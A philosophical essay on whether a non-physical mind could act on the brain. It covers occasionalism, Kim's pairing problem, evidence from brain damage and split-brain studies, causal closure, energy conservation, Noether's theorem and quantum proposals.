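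Malebranche applied the same reasoning to bodies, so on his view one billiard ball doesn't really cause another to move. He held that God acts by general laws, which is why the same disturbance in the brain reliably goes with the same sensation. He also argued that moving an arm requires sending animal spirits down the right nerves to the right muscles. People who have never heard of nerves move their arms easily, often more gracefully than anatomists, so he concluded that they are not the true cause of the movement.

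Leibniz complained that occasionalism amounted to a perpetual miracle. On his own theory of pre-established harmony, each soul produces all its states in sequence from its own nature, and at the creation God chose souls and bodies whose states would always match. Pierre Bayle objected by imagining a dog that is happily eating when someone hits it with a stick. He asked why the dog's pleasure should suddenly give way to pain if its soul would have passed through the same states without any stick. Leibniz answered that the soul had already been perceiving the man's approach, too faintly to notice, and that the pain grew out of those perceptions.

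Malebranche and Leibniz can both say which body belongs to which soul. For Malebranche, God's laws connect the two, and for Leibniz, a soul's body is the one it represents most distinctly. But both appeal to God for the connection that needed explaining. On both views, a blow to the head makes someone lose consciousness only in the sense that the one regularly accompanies the other.

### Causes that do not push

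Hume took over much of Malebranche's argument but left out God. In his *Treatise*, he argued that we never perceive a necessary connection, even between billiard balls. We see one ball strike another and the second one move, and after enough such cases we come to expect it. If causation is only this constant conjunction of one kind of event with another, we can't rule out anything in advance as the cause of anything else. Hume concluded that the motion of matter may well cause thought.

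The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the simplest objection to mind-body interaction to the billiard-ball picture of causation, in which one body moves another by touching it. A dualist can reject that picture without accepting Hume's account of causation, since Newton's law of gravitation does not require bodies to touch.

So Elisabeth's original premise is no longer a good reason to reject interaction. But Newton's law also lets us calculate how strongly two bodies attract each other from their masses and the distance between them. Nobody has a comparable law for what a soul will do to a brain, and a non-spatial soul is not at any distance from a brain.

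### Two guns and two souls

Jaegwon Kim turned this last point into a new objection, the pairing problem. Speaks (2006), in *Arguments against dualism*, explains it with Kim's example of two guns that fire at the same moment and kill two people. We can find out which shot killed which person by tracing a continuous path through space from each gun to its victim. The positions of the guns and the people determine the answer even if nobody traces the paths.

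Suppose two people decide at the same moment to raise a hand, and both hands go up. Each decision surely caused that person's own hand to move. But if the decisions occurred in souls outside space, we cannot trace a path from either decision to a hand, and neither soul is closer to one hand than to the other. Constant conjunction does not help us match decisions to hands, because "people's decisions to raise a hand are followed by hands going up" is true however we pair them.

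Kim thinks that nothing could make it true that one soul rather than the other moved a particular hand, which is a different problem from how we could find out. As Speaks notes, Kim raises the same problem for two souls that act on each other, so the problem comes from souls being outside space, whether or not a material body is involved.

Shiller, in *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, sets out the argument in roughly these steps.

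1. If two things differ in what they can affect, they must also differ in their intrinsic properties or in their relations to the things affected.
2. If interactionism is true, two exactly similar minds could control two exactly similar brains, each affecting only its own.
3. Minds have no relations to brains that could account for this difference.
4. So interactionism is false.

The second step is easiest to understand by imagining a perfect duplicate of someone in a distant galaxy. Real people's minds differ, but not in ways that seem relevant. A fondness for opera, for example, does not fit a mind to one brain rather than another. Shiller prefers a weaker version of the argument, on which unexplained differences in causal power are possible but make a theory less plausible the more of them it needs, and interactionists would need billions.

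### Ways to tie a soul to a brain

A dualist may reject the first step. Davidson (2019), in *Putting the Ghost Back in the Machine*, suggests that causation may be a basic relation, so that one soul acts on this body and the other does not, with no further explanation. We may also have no deeper account of what makes it true that a bat's striking a ball caused the ball to fly. Lycan (2012), in *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?*, also takes this reply seriously and notes that comparable puzzles arise between purely physical things.

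Shiller objects that if the link is basic, nothing explains why it lasts. A mind could just as easily control a different brain tomorrow. Since this never seems to happen, something probably explains the pairing. He also notes that followers of Hume can't make sense of basic causal links, because for them the causal facts depend on the overall pattern of events. So a dualist who answers Elisabeth by appealing to constant conjunction can't then answer Kim by saying that two cases with the same pattern differ in what caused what.

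Dualists could also give souls locations in space, as Elisabeth had proposed. Henry More and Isaac Newton both did, and Lycan sees no good reason to deny that minds are roughly where central nervous systems are. He says they would still be immaterial, since they would have no mass or charge and would not consist of atoms. Kim replied that we would need a principle for deciding where each soul is, and asked why they couldn't all be in the empty coffee mug on his desk. Putting a soul in a particular brain because it interacts with that brain would be circular. And if several souls can share one place, their locations don't pair them with anything, but if they exclude one another from places, they begin to look like material objects.

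Davidson answers the last point by comparing souls to ghosts, which would be in space without weighing anything or obeying the laws that govern ordinary matter. He finds the demand for a principle harder to meet. He proposes that the brain generates the soul, as Hasker holds, so a soul is where its brain is because that brain produced it there. Shiller discusses the related idea that each brain gives rise to a mind with just the properties needed to affect that particular brain.

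The best reply is that a mind depends on a particular brain because that brain produced it. This also explains why minds appear when brains develop. But producing a mind is also causation, so if two identical brains each produce a mind at the same moment, the reply must explain what makes it true that the first brain produced the first mind. Davidson can answer that the first mind appeared in the first brain. A dualist who holds that minds are outside space can't say this, and has to treat the link between each brain and its mind as basic.

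Even a mind with its own brain has to affect the right parts of it. Shiller calls this the neural discernment problem. To pick up a cup of tea, a mind would have to excite some neurons and leave their neighbors alone, then switch to others a moment later. The neurons that control the hand differ from those that control the foot mainly in how they connect to other neurons, with no systematic difference in the cells themselves. If a mind acted only where it overlapped the brain, it would have to keep changing into elaborate shapes to touch exactly the right cells. Malebranche had raised a similar problem about people who know nothing of their nerves.

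An interactionist might suggest that the mind sends a few simple signals and the brain learns what to do with them, as people learn to move a cursor through electrodes implanted in the brain. That would reduce the precision required, but the brain could learn only if the same decision regularly affected the same cells and different decisions affected different ones. The problem also arises for property dualists who think that pain helps to move the hand. They have to explain how the painfulness of a brain state affects some neurons and not others, although they need no link between a soul and a brain. Epiphenomenalists avoid this difficulty because they hold that painfulness does not affect any neurons.

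### Damage, drugs and electrodes

The pairing problem would arise even if minds needed brains only to see and to move, but they seem to need them for much more. Damage to an area on the underside of the brain, toward the back, can make a person lose all color vision, and some of these patients say they can no longer imagine colors either. Some kinds of dementia change a person's character, so that someone who was considerate becomes indifferent to their family and sees nothing wrong with this. After a stroke on the right side of the brain, some people with a paralyzed left arm insist that they can move it.

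General anesthetics seem to remove experience altogether, but it is hard to be certain because patients usually also receive a muscle relaxant, which could leave a conscious patient unable to respond. In the isolated forearm test, doctors use a cuff to keep the relaxant out of one arm and then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. Lennertz and colleagues tried this in 2023 with 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 of them (11%) responded after a breathing tube was inserted. Patients who respond in such tests rarely remember it afterward. These cases show that some patients remain conscious under a given dose. Descartes could have cited them to support his claim that we forget the thoughts we have in deep sleep, but they do not show that consciousness continues however far a drug suppresses the brain.

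Electrical stimulation of the brain produces experiences as well as movements. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on awake epileptic patients, and some of them vividly experienced music or familiar scenes when he touched the brain's surface with an electrode. When he made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He never found a place where the current made anyone decide or believe something, and he came to favor dualism partly for this reason.

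Later surgeons came closer to producing a decision with an electrode. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients undergoing awake brain surgery. Stimulating part of the parietal cortex made patients feel a strong wish to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, they believed that they had moved, although their muscles had done nothing. A wish to move is not yet a considered decision, so Penfield's claim may still hold for decisions of that kind. But it can't hold for willing in general, because stimulation produced the wish to move.

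### Split brains

The corpus callosum is a band of about 200 million nerve fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing a patient known as W.J. in the early 1960s. They relied on the fact that each half of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, while speech usually depends on the left half. The patient stared at a central point, and the experimenters flashed something to one side too briefly for him to move his eyes toward it.

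W.J. could describe what appeared on the right. When a light appeared on the left, he said he had seen nothing, although he could press a key with his left hand to signal it. In further tests, a small series of patients used the left hand to pick out by touch objects whose pictures they denied having seen. Sperry concluded that the surgery had left patients with two separate streams of consciousness.

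Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed a patient called P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. When asked to choose matching pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. He then explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere apparently had not seen the snow and made up a reason for what the left hand had done.

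In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned whether split-brain patients really have two minds. They tested two patients, both of whom could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field and roughly where. Yet they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues inferred that perception was divided but consciousness was not. Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that the hemispheres might be exchanging information through the remaining connections lower in the brain, or through small movements that one hemisphere makes and the other detects. This is hard to rule out with only two patients, tested many years after surgery.

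In 2025, Tyler Santander and colleagues, including Gazzaniga and Volz, used brain scans to measure how closely activity in one hemisphere followed activity in the other while patients rested. After a complete cut, this coordination largely broke down. Where surgeons had left about a centimeter of fibers at the back, it looked nearly normal. The results suggest that very few fibers can keep the hemispheres working together, but they don't show how many conscious subjects there are, because the scans measured coordination rather than experience.

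These patients present a dilemma for anyone who infers a partless soul from the unity of consciousness. If Sperry was right, cutting a physical band can turn one subject into two, which is hard to understand if the subject has no parts. If Pinto and colleagues were right, a single subject is aware of both shapes but can't compare them, whereas the argument assumed, as in Brentano's example of the blind man and the deaf man, that a single subject could make such comparisons. A dualist can answer that the soul needs the brain to bring the two shapes together first, but then the brain explains the comparison, not the soul's simplicity. Hasker can more easily accept that a divided brain might produce two fields of consciousness.

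### The brain as an instrument

Paul Churchland used such findings to argue against substance dualism. If the mind relies on the brain only to supply sensations and carry out decisions, he reasoned, then reason, emotion and consciousness should be "relatively invulnerable to direct control or pathology" through the brain. But they are very vulnerable, and he thought this came close to refuting substance dualism. He exempted property dualism because its defenders agree that mental activity takes place in the brain.

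Elisabeth had anticipated him in June 1643, when she wrote that it was hard to see how a soul that had learned to reason well could lose this ability "because of some vaporous condition of the body" if it could exist without the body and had nothing in common with it. Descartes's surviving reply does not address this point.

Lycan questions Churchland's assumption that an immaterial mind would need the brain for very little. Such a mind might require constant, finely tuned processing in the brain for all its activity. Most people can't do complicated arithmetic without a calculator, and perhaps no mind can do complicated reasoning without a brain. Similarly, a violinist with a broken violin plays badly or not at all, but that doesn't show that the violinist and the violin are the same thing.

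The comparison of the mind to a violinist and the brain to a violin fits some findings better than others. A violinist whose strings have snapped still knows what the piece should sound like and notices that something is wrong, but a stroke patient who denies that an arm is paralyzed doesn't notice the problem. Dementia can also change what a person cares about. To explain these cases, the dualist has to say that the mind also needs the brain to form its values and to judge its own condition. This is consistent, but it leaves very little that the mind can do without the brain.

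Lycan also says Descartes knew that the mind depends on the brain in detailed ways. That is true of sensation, memory and imagination. But Descartes told his critic Pierre Gassendi that the brain is of no use in pure understanding, so his theory predicted that this kind of reasoning would not depend on the brain, which looks false.

| View | What we should expect after brain damage |
|---|---|
| Physicalism | Any mental ability can fail, because each depends on something physical |
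| Property dualism | The same, given psychophysical laws |
| Hasker's dualism | Any ability can fail, because the brain produces and sustains the mind |
| The brain as an instrument | Some abilities fail, but the view does not specify which |
| Descartes's dualism | Sensation, imagination and movement suffer, but pure understanding does not |

Probability theory makes the comparison clearer. Let *E* stand for the evidence that every kind of mental activity depends on the brain. Bayes's theorem implies that

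odds of physicalism over dualism after *E* = odds before *E* × P(*E* | physicalism) / P(*E* | dualism).

Suppose that physicalism makes *E* almost certain, while the bare claim that minds are immaterial gives it a probability of one in five. The evidence then multiplies the odds in favor of physicalism by about five. One in five is only an illustration, but any probability well below one would also shift the odds toward physicalism. Dualists can raise the probability by adding that the mind needs the brain for everything, but this more specific theory starts out less probable unless they have independent reasons for the addition. Hasker has such reasons, since he thinks that minds arose within nature. So the evidence of dependence counts heavily against Descartes, less against those who call the brain an instrument, and hardly at all against Hasker.

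### Why neural correlates do not settle the matter

This evidence does not help us choose between physicalism and property dualism, and neither would more precise evidence of the same kind. Neuroscientists look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the minimal brain activity sufficient for a particular experience. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large group of laboratories, published a test of two leading theories of consciousness in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on each theory's predictions.

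According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. The theory's supporters predicted a burst of activity there when an image appears and another when it disappears. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts form a causally unified whole. Its supporters expect to find such a structure mainly toward the back of the brain, and they predicted that areas there would stay synchronized for as long as someone sees the image.

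The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It used scanners that track blood flow for some people, sensors that detect magnetic fields for others, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients for the rest. Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people saw. Some areas at the back of the brain responded for as long as the image lasted, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronization it also predicted. The prefrontal cortex mostly lacked the predicted second burst of activity when the image disappeared, and it carried little information about some features of the images, such as which way a face was turned. The results therefore challenged both theories.

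Suppose a later experiment fully confirms the workspace theory, and a person feels a burn whenever the brain broadcasts information about it. A physicalist will say that the pain is the broadcast, while Chalmers could say that a basic law connects the two. Both expect the same recordings from every healthy person, every patient under anesthesia and every split-brain patient. An interactionist might expect some neurons to fire without sufficient physical causes, but the consortium did not design its experiment to look for those.

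## Causal closure and the conservation of energy

The most influential argument for physicalism assumes that no neuron ever needs a non-physical cause in order to fire. When the person at the stove burns a hand, the pain seems to make them reach for the cold tap. The arm moves because muscles contract, and the muscles contract because nerve cells fire. If earlier physical events are enough to make those cells fire, a non-physical pain has nothing left to do. In a form close to Papineau's, the argument runs:

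1. Experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of experiences do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So experiences are physical.

The second premise is causal closure. Epiphenomenalists reject the first premise and a few dualists reject the third, but interactionists usually have to reject closure.

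Unlike Kim's pairing problem, which concerns souls, this argument threatens both substance and property dualism. If physical events are sufficient to make a motor neuron fire, they leave nothing for an immaterial soul or a non-physical property of the brain to contribute. Property dualists who hold that pain can move the hand therefore need an answer as much as Descartes does.

The exact wording of closure matters. Suppose that some nerve activity is sufficient to cause a non-physical pain, and that the pain is sufficient to cause the arm to move. The nerve activity is then a sufficient physical cause of the movement, so closure as stated above holds, even though the nerve activity moves the arm only by causing the pain. *Causal closure principles and emergentism* compares several versions of the principle, including one of Papineau's on which physical causes "suffice by physical law" to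 fix the chances of their effects. Physicalists need this stronger version, which rules out the case above because the law linking nerve activity to pain is psychophysical. Papineau's version also allows for quantum mechanics, which usually assigns events only chances.

### Papineau's history

Reasoning alone cannot establish causal closure, because there is no contradiction in the idea that something nonphysical causes a physical event. Papineau instead bases closure on the history of science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) describes in four stages.

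In the early seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers held that one body acts on another only by striking it. Descartes also thought that the total quantity of motion, measured as size times speed, never changes. *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* explains how this law left room for the mind. If the mind turns an eastbound particle in the brain north at the same speed, Descartes's total stays the same. Leibniz replaced Descartes's law with two others, the conservation of momentum, which has a direction, and the conservation of what we now call kinetic energy. Turning the particle changes its momentum, so Leibniz concluded that the mind cannot turn it and took this to support his theory of pre-established harmony.

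Newton's physics reopened the question because it allowed forces that act without contact and set no limit on how many kinds of force there are. Early Newtonians believed in vital and mental forces alongside magnetic and chemical ones.

The third stage began in the middle of the nineteenth century, when physicists accepted that the sum of kinetic and potential energy stays constant. Hermann von Helmholtz, who did much to persuade them, opposed the idea of vital forces. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* reports his reasoning that if a life force could briefly suspend a body's weight, an organism could lift the body without using energy, let its weight return, and use the fall to do work, making the organism a perpetual motion machine. Papineau points out that this argument excludes only erratic forces. A mental force could obey a strict law and return in one form whatever energy it took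 in another, and many Victorians believed in a "nervous energy" of this kind.

According to Papineau, twentieth-century physiology finally persuaded most scientists of causal closure. Researchers studied living tissue, especially nerve cells, in detail and found no effects that required a force unique to living bodies. By the 1950s few scientists still believed in special mental or vital forces, and philosophers began publishing arguments for physicalism that relied on closure.

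This history answers the complaint that physicalism is a fashion, because opinion about the mind followed opinion about physical causes. It is less clear that the physiologists' failure to find special forces shows that there are none. In 1952, for instance, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by currents of sodium and potassium, but they used a large nerve fiber from a squid, and no interactionist expects a mind to act on a fiber that has been removed from the body. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, makes a similar point about vital forces. Descartes thought that the living body is a machine, so he would have expected physiologists to find nothing unusual in the stomach or the elbow.

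Papineau's inference still has some force. The cells in a working human brain are of the same general kind as the cells in the dish, and interactionists must suppose that the brain cells obey an extra law only when a conscious mind is present. Most scientists would want evidence before believing that about any other organ. But the inference extrapolates from tissue physiologists have studied to tissue they have not, and it is weakest for the few cells on which a mind would act.

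### Energy as a local balance

Many philosophers think the conservation of energy is enough to refute interactionism, without evidence from physiology. Dennett argued that changing a particle's path means accelerating it, which takes energy, and that an immaterial mind has none. So if minds moved particles in the brain, energy would appear from nowhere.

In schoolbooks, the law says that the total energy of a closed system stays constant. This version is awkward to apply to a brain, which constantly takes in sugar and gives off heat, and cosmologists doubt that the universe as a whole has a definite total. Physicists use a local version. Let ρ be the density of energy at a point and **J** the flow of energy through it. Then at every place and time

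∂ρ/∂t + ∇·**J** = 0.

The first term is the rate at which energy builds up at the point, and the second is the rate at which it flows away. Since they add up to zero, the energy in any region changes only when energy crosses its boundary. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, compare this to counting the people in a room. As long as nobody is born or dies there, the number changes only when someone walks through a door.

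Some well-known attempts to reconcile interactionism with conservation fail because of the local law. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind only redistributes the brain's energy, and C. J. Ducasse suggested that energy vanishing in one place might reappear in another. Energy that jumps between places without crossing the space between them breaks the local law at both ends, even if the total never changes. W. D. Hart proposed that minds have psychic energy, which converts into physical energy at a fixed rate. Cucu and Pitts ask what rate of change in a belief would balance a one-gram mass moving at two meters per second, and they doubt that the question has an answer.

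### Noether's theorem

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether explained why conservation laws hold when they do. Her theorem applies to any theory whose equations follow from a principle of least action, including the basic theories of classical physics. It connects each conservation law with a symmetry, meaning a change that leaves the laws of the theory unchanged. Energy is conserved when the laws are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved when they are the same everywhere in space.

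A single particle shows how the connection with time works. Suppose that it has mass *m*, speed *v* and a potential energy *U*(*x*, *t*), which may depend on the time *t* as well as on the position *x*. Its total energy is *E* = ½*mv*² + *U*. The rate of change of *E* is

d*E*/d*t* = *v*(*m* d*v*/d*t* + ∂*U*/∂*x*) + ∂*U*/∂*t*.

The force on the particle is −∂*U*/∂*x*, so by Newton's second law the bracket is zero. That leaves d*E*/d*t* = ∂*U*/∂*t*. If the rule for the force never changes, ∂*U*/∂*t* is zero and the energy stays constant. If the particle is on a stretched spring and someone stiffens the spring at noon, the energy jumps at noon.

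When a person stiffens a spring, we can restore the energy balance by counting that person as part of the system, but when a soul acts, there is nothing physical to add. Lowe's proposal that the mind acts by slightly altering a constant of nature inside the brain, such as the charge of the electron, has the same problem. He hoped this would avoid creating energy, but Cucu and Pitts calculate that a constant that varies with time changes the energy in much the same way as stiffening the spring.

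Pitts relies mainly on the converse of Noether's theorem, which she also proved. If energy and momentum are conserved everywhere, the laws must be the same at all times and places. A person's soul, if it acts at all, acts only on one brain during one lifetime, so its action breaks this symmetry and conservation fails there. Pitts says the objection amounts to complaining that "the problem with souls pushing on bodies is that then souls push on bodies," because anyone who assumes that conservation holds in the brain has already assumed that no soul acts on it.

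If nonphysical minds acted on matter, energy conservation would fail only where and when they acted. It would still hold in refrigerators, for example, and engineers could go on designing them as before. Dualism would therefore not cause the collapse of physics, chemistry, biology and economics that the philosopher Mario Bunge feared.

Pitts and Cucu are right that conservation is conditional, so it can't be treated as a law that nothing could break. A physicalist can still use it as evidence. Energy has been conserved in every kind of system physicists have checked, which is some reason to expect it to be conserved in brains. Pitts answers that the sample is biased, since it consists largely of systems such as steam engines, on which nobody thought minds acted. He also says that interactionists have independent arguments for their view, unlike someone who doubts for no reason that energy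 is conserved in Vanuatu. How much the evidence counts therefore depends on how good those arguments are.

Pitts's argument has a gap, though, that property dualists could use. He argues that because minds act only in certain places, their influence must break the symmetry. But electric forces also act only near charges, and they break no symmetry, because charges obey the same law everywhere. Suppose that one basic law connects certain brain states with pain and another determines what force pain exerts. The force would occur only in brains, but the laws would be the same at all times and places. Papineau allows for this kind of law-governed mental force, and some emergentists might welcome it. They would have to posit a new form of energy in the brain and say where it is located. If they could, energy would be conserved even though closure was false, so even a perfect energy balance in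 the brain would not prove closure.

### The appeal to general relativity

The dualists Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins have offered a bolder reply. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, physicists cannot agree on how much energy the gravitational field has at any given place. Many conclude that the theory contains no real local law of energy conservation. If they are right, a mind that acts on the body does not violate such a law.

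Cucu and Pitts reply that general relativity does have conservation laws, at least formally, and infinitely many of them. Physicists dispute their physical meaning. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, Pitts (2019) avoids this dispute by calculating what would happen if something non-physical acted on matter. Einstein's equations set the curvature of space-time equal to a quantity that describes the energy and momentum of matter. The curvature satisfies a mathematical identity whatever happens, so that quantity must satisfy it too. In the simplest model, the mind's influence is a single number at each point of space and time, and Pitts finds that the equations hold only if this number is the same at every point. A decision to raise an arm does not affect the whole universe equally, so the number must be zero.

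General relativity therefore makes interaction harder, and this objection, unlike the older one, does not assume its conclusion. But Pitts admits that the difficulty may shrink in more complicated models. An interactionist who already limits conservation to places where no mind acts could limit Einstein's equations in the same way, though that means revising one of the best-tested theories in physics.

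### Opening an ion channel

How much energy would a mind need? A nerve impulse starts when channels, which are proteins in the cell's membrane, open and let sodium ions in. At rest, the inside of the cell is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside, and an impulse starts at about −55. Suppose that opening one channel means moving the equivalent of ten elementary charges across the full 70 millivolts. The work required is

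10 × (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) × (0.07 volts) ≈ 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

That is about the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its standard fuel, and about 25 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature.

One channel would not normally be enough to start an impulse. In *Mental intervention in quantum scattering of ions without violating conservation laws*, Summhammer (2024) calculates that about 1,800 positive ions must enter a piece of nerve fiber four micrometers long and four wide to raise its voltage from −70 to −55 millivolts. This looks too low. A membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, and the textbook value of one microfarad per square centimeter gives about 47,000 ions. An open channel lets in several thousand ions per millisecond, so ten channels might be enough, or perhaps a hundred if much of the charge leaks into the rest of the cell. The mind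 would then have to supply around 10⁻¹⁷ joules to open the channels, after which the ions would flow in by themselves.

No one could detect such an input by measuring energy. If a mind gave 10⁻¹⁷ joules to each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons every second, the total would be less than a millionth of a watt, while a resting human body gives off about a hundred watts. To notice the difference, researchers would have to account for the body's energy to one part in a hundred million. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield, whom Pitts quotes, grants that any gains might be too small to measure, but adds that interactionists have to show that the gains are likely to be small. The calculation above gives some support for that claim.

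Researchers can, however, detect the opening of a single channel by sealing a fine glass pipette against the membrane and recording the current. But the random jostling of molecules opens channels all the time, so one unexpected opening would not show that a mind had intervened. A mind's influence could be detected only in how often and when channels open.

### Quantum loopholes

Some interactionists hope that quantum mechanics would let a mind act without adding energy. One proposal is that a mind might hide its contribution within the uncertainty described by Heisenberg's principle, on which a system's energy is uncertain by at least ħ/(2Δ*t*) over a time Δ*t*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke examined this proposal in *Neuroscience, quantum indeterminism and the Cartesian soul* (2014). Discover's *Could quantum mechanics save the soul?* quotes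 his figure for ten milliseconds, which is 5.2 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. The formula gives about 5 × 10⁻³³, but even Clarke's larger figure is some twenty billion times too small to open a channel. Amplifying tiny disturbances in the brain would not help, because the brain would also amplify the far larger thermal ones.

Other proposals use quantum chance instead. Physicists describe a system by its wave function, which usually covers many possible outcomes. On some interpretations, measuring the system "collapses" the wave function to a single outcome, and the Born rule gives the chance of each. In 1992, the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that a nerve ending's release of its chemical messenger is a quantum event of this kind, and that an intention briefly makes it more probable. Summhammer's own model concerns collisions between ions and water molecules. Every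 possible outcome of a collision conserves energy and momentum, so a mind could steer ions toward the place where an impulse starts by choosing among outcomes, without breaking either conservation law. He accepts that the combined result would be extremely improbable by ordinary physics. It would violate the second law of thermodynamics and cool the spot very slightly.

All such proposals face a dilemma. Suppose that physics gives a nerve ending a one-in-four chance of releasing its messenger. If it releases the messenger a quarter of the time whatever the person decides, the decision makes no difference to the chances. If it does so nearly every time the person decides to lift an arm, experimenters could sort the trials by decision and find that the Born rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that quantum chance by itself gives non-physical causes no room, because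 closure requires only that physical circumstances fix the chances. An interactionist who takes the second option is saying that quantum mechanics is wrong about brains. That position is coherent, but it conflicts with physics no less than the claim that energy conservation fails there. Mohrhoff accepts in *Interactionism, energy conservation, and the violation of physical laws* that interactionism implies departures from physical law even if we exploit quantum indeterminism.

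In *Quantum Interactive Dualism* and related work, the physicist Henry Stapp tries to avoid the dilemma by proposing that the mind chooses which measurement takes place and when, while the outcomes still obey the Born rule. Measuring a system repeatedly in quick succession can keep it from changing (the quantum Zeno effect), and altering the measurement slightly each time can even lead the system step by step into a new state. On Stapp's view, mental effort holds a pattern of brain activity in place through such repeated measurement until the body acts on it.

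In Stapp's theory, the mind makes a difference to the brain, since the same brain would develop differently if the mind chose other measurements. But causal closure is then false, because the brain's physical state no longer fixes the chances of what happens next. The theory also requires delicate quantum states to matter in warm, wet tissue. Summhammer says that the states ions enter when they collide typically last less than a picosecond, and a nerve impulse lasts about a billion times as long. Clarke found no evidence that longer-lasting quantum states play any part in communication between neurons.

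David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explore the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function. This could give experience a physical effect even if every outcome obeys the Born rule, because a system behaves differently after a collapse than it would have without one. Cucu objects that Chalmers and McQueen also hold that physical states fix experiences and that the physical world is closed, so their view doesn't let the mind change what the brain would have done anyway. Summhammer notes that they leave open whether a consciousness that makes choices must follow the Born rule. If it doesn't have to, they face the second half of the dilemma.

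### Cucu's search for the first neuron

In *Turning the Tables*, Cucu claims that the evidence from neuroscience favors interactionism. Papineau and Barbara Montero have written that physiologists established by the mid-twentieth century that all physical effects have physical causes, even in brains. Cucu starts by objecting, fairly, that no one has traced the complete physical causes of even one voluntary movement.

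Cucu considers movements people make without an outside signal. Activity rises first in the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, then in several frontal areas, and finally in the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. Neurons normally fire because other neurons stimulate them, but this chain can't go back forever, so Cucu thinks some neuron or group of neurons must start it. He rejects each candidate he considers for a physical cause of that first increase in firing.

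| Possible cause | Why Cucu rejects it |
|---|---|
| A stimulus from outside the body | Movements that a stimulus triggers take a different route through the brain |
| A hormone | Hormones act too slowly, and no gland seems to act directly on the right neurons |
| Pacemaker cells, which fire by themselves | He doubts that the brain has any, and their rhythm would be too regular |
| A chemical that opens channels directly | The known examples are drugs and poisons from outside the body |
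| An unusually fast molecule striking a channel | This happens too rarely, and at best explains the usual rate of firing, not an increase |
| A random quantum event | The timing does not match the pattern of voluntary movements |

He concludes that the proteins in the first neuron probably change shape without any physical source of energy. Interactionism predicts such a failure of energy conservation, so he takes this as evidence for a non-physical mind. He admits that future research might find a physical mechanism.

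This argument has several problems. Cucu is wrong about pacemaker cells. Neuroscientists know of many neurons that fire rhythmically without any input, including some in the basal ganglia, where his sequence begins. Their rhythm need not match that of our actions, because other neurons constantly speed them up or slow them down.

He also underestimates the effects of chance. He cites an estimate that each release site in a nerve ending on a frog's muscle spontaneously releases its messenger once every 100 to 1,000 seconds, and he says that one neuron may connect to as many as 10,000 others. At the frog's rate, a neuron with 10,000 inputs would receive 10 to 100 spontaneous signals every second. These would sometimes arrive close together, and a network that is already active could amplify them. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that self-initiated movements begin in much this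 way, with fluctuations in background activity influencing when a movement starts. Cucu replies that we still need to explain why the brain differs just before a voluntary movement, and that the fluctuations might themselves be an effect of the mind. They might, but if random activity can produce the difference, we don't need a mind to explain it.

The last step of Cucu's argument is the weakest. He says that one could check for a failure of energy conservation by comparing the energy flowing into a system with the energy flowing out, but he cites no such measurement for a neuron. Instead, he infers the failure from the lack of a known physical cause. His argument usefully corrects Montero and Papineau by showing that closure goes beyond what physiologists have demonstrated, but it is not evidence that closure is false.

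### Can physics state closure at all?

A different worry is that the sciences meant to support causal closure do not mention causes. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, give the example of Newton's law, *f* = *ma*. The equation does not distinguish the roles of force and acceleration, although we change an object's acceleration by pushing it and cannot normally change the push by changing the acceleration. Researchers who study causation mark this difference by writing *a* := *f*/*m*, which means that *f* sets *a* and not the other way around. Physicists do not need this symbol. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that physics can express determinism, on which earlier physical states fix later ones, but not causal closure. In their own model, a system's higher-level organization causes changes in its parts, so causal closure fails, even though every physical state still follows from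 earlier ones.

*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* argues that no set of physical truths implies closure. In its example, a cue ball is about to knock another ball into a pocket. Ectoplasm, a ghostly substance, is about to stop that ball, but another ghostly substance stops the ectoplasm first, and the ball drops as usual. The ball would not have dropped without the second substance, so on many theories of causation that substance is one of the causes. Yet every physical event is the same as it would have been without either substance, and energy is conserved. Sophie Gibb has developed a similar dualist account of how minds affect bodies.

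The billiard story shows that closure doesn't follow from conservation laws, but it doesn't help interactionists much. To use it, they would have to believe that something non-physical is always about to interfere with our movements, and that our decisions work by preventing it from doing so.

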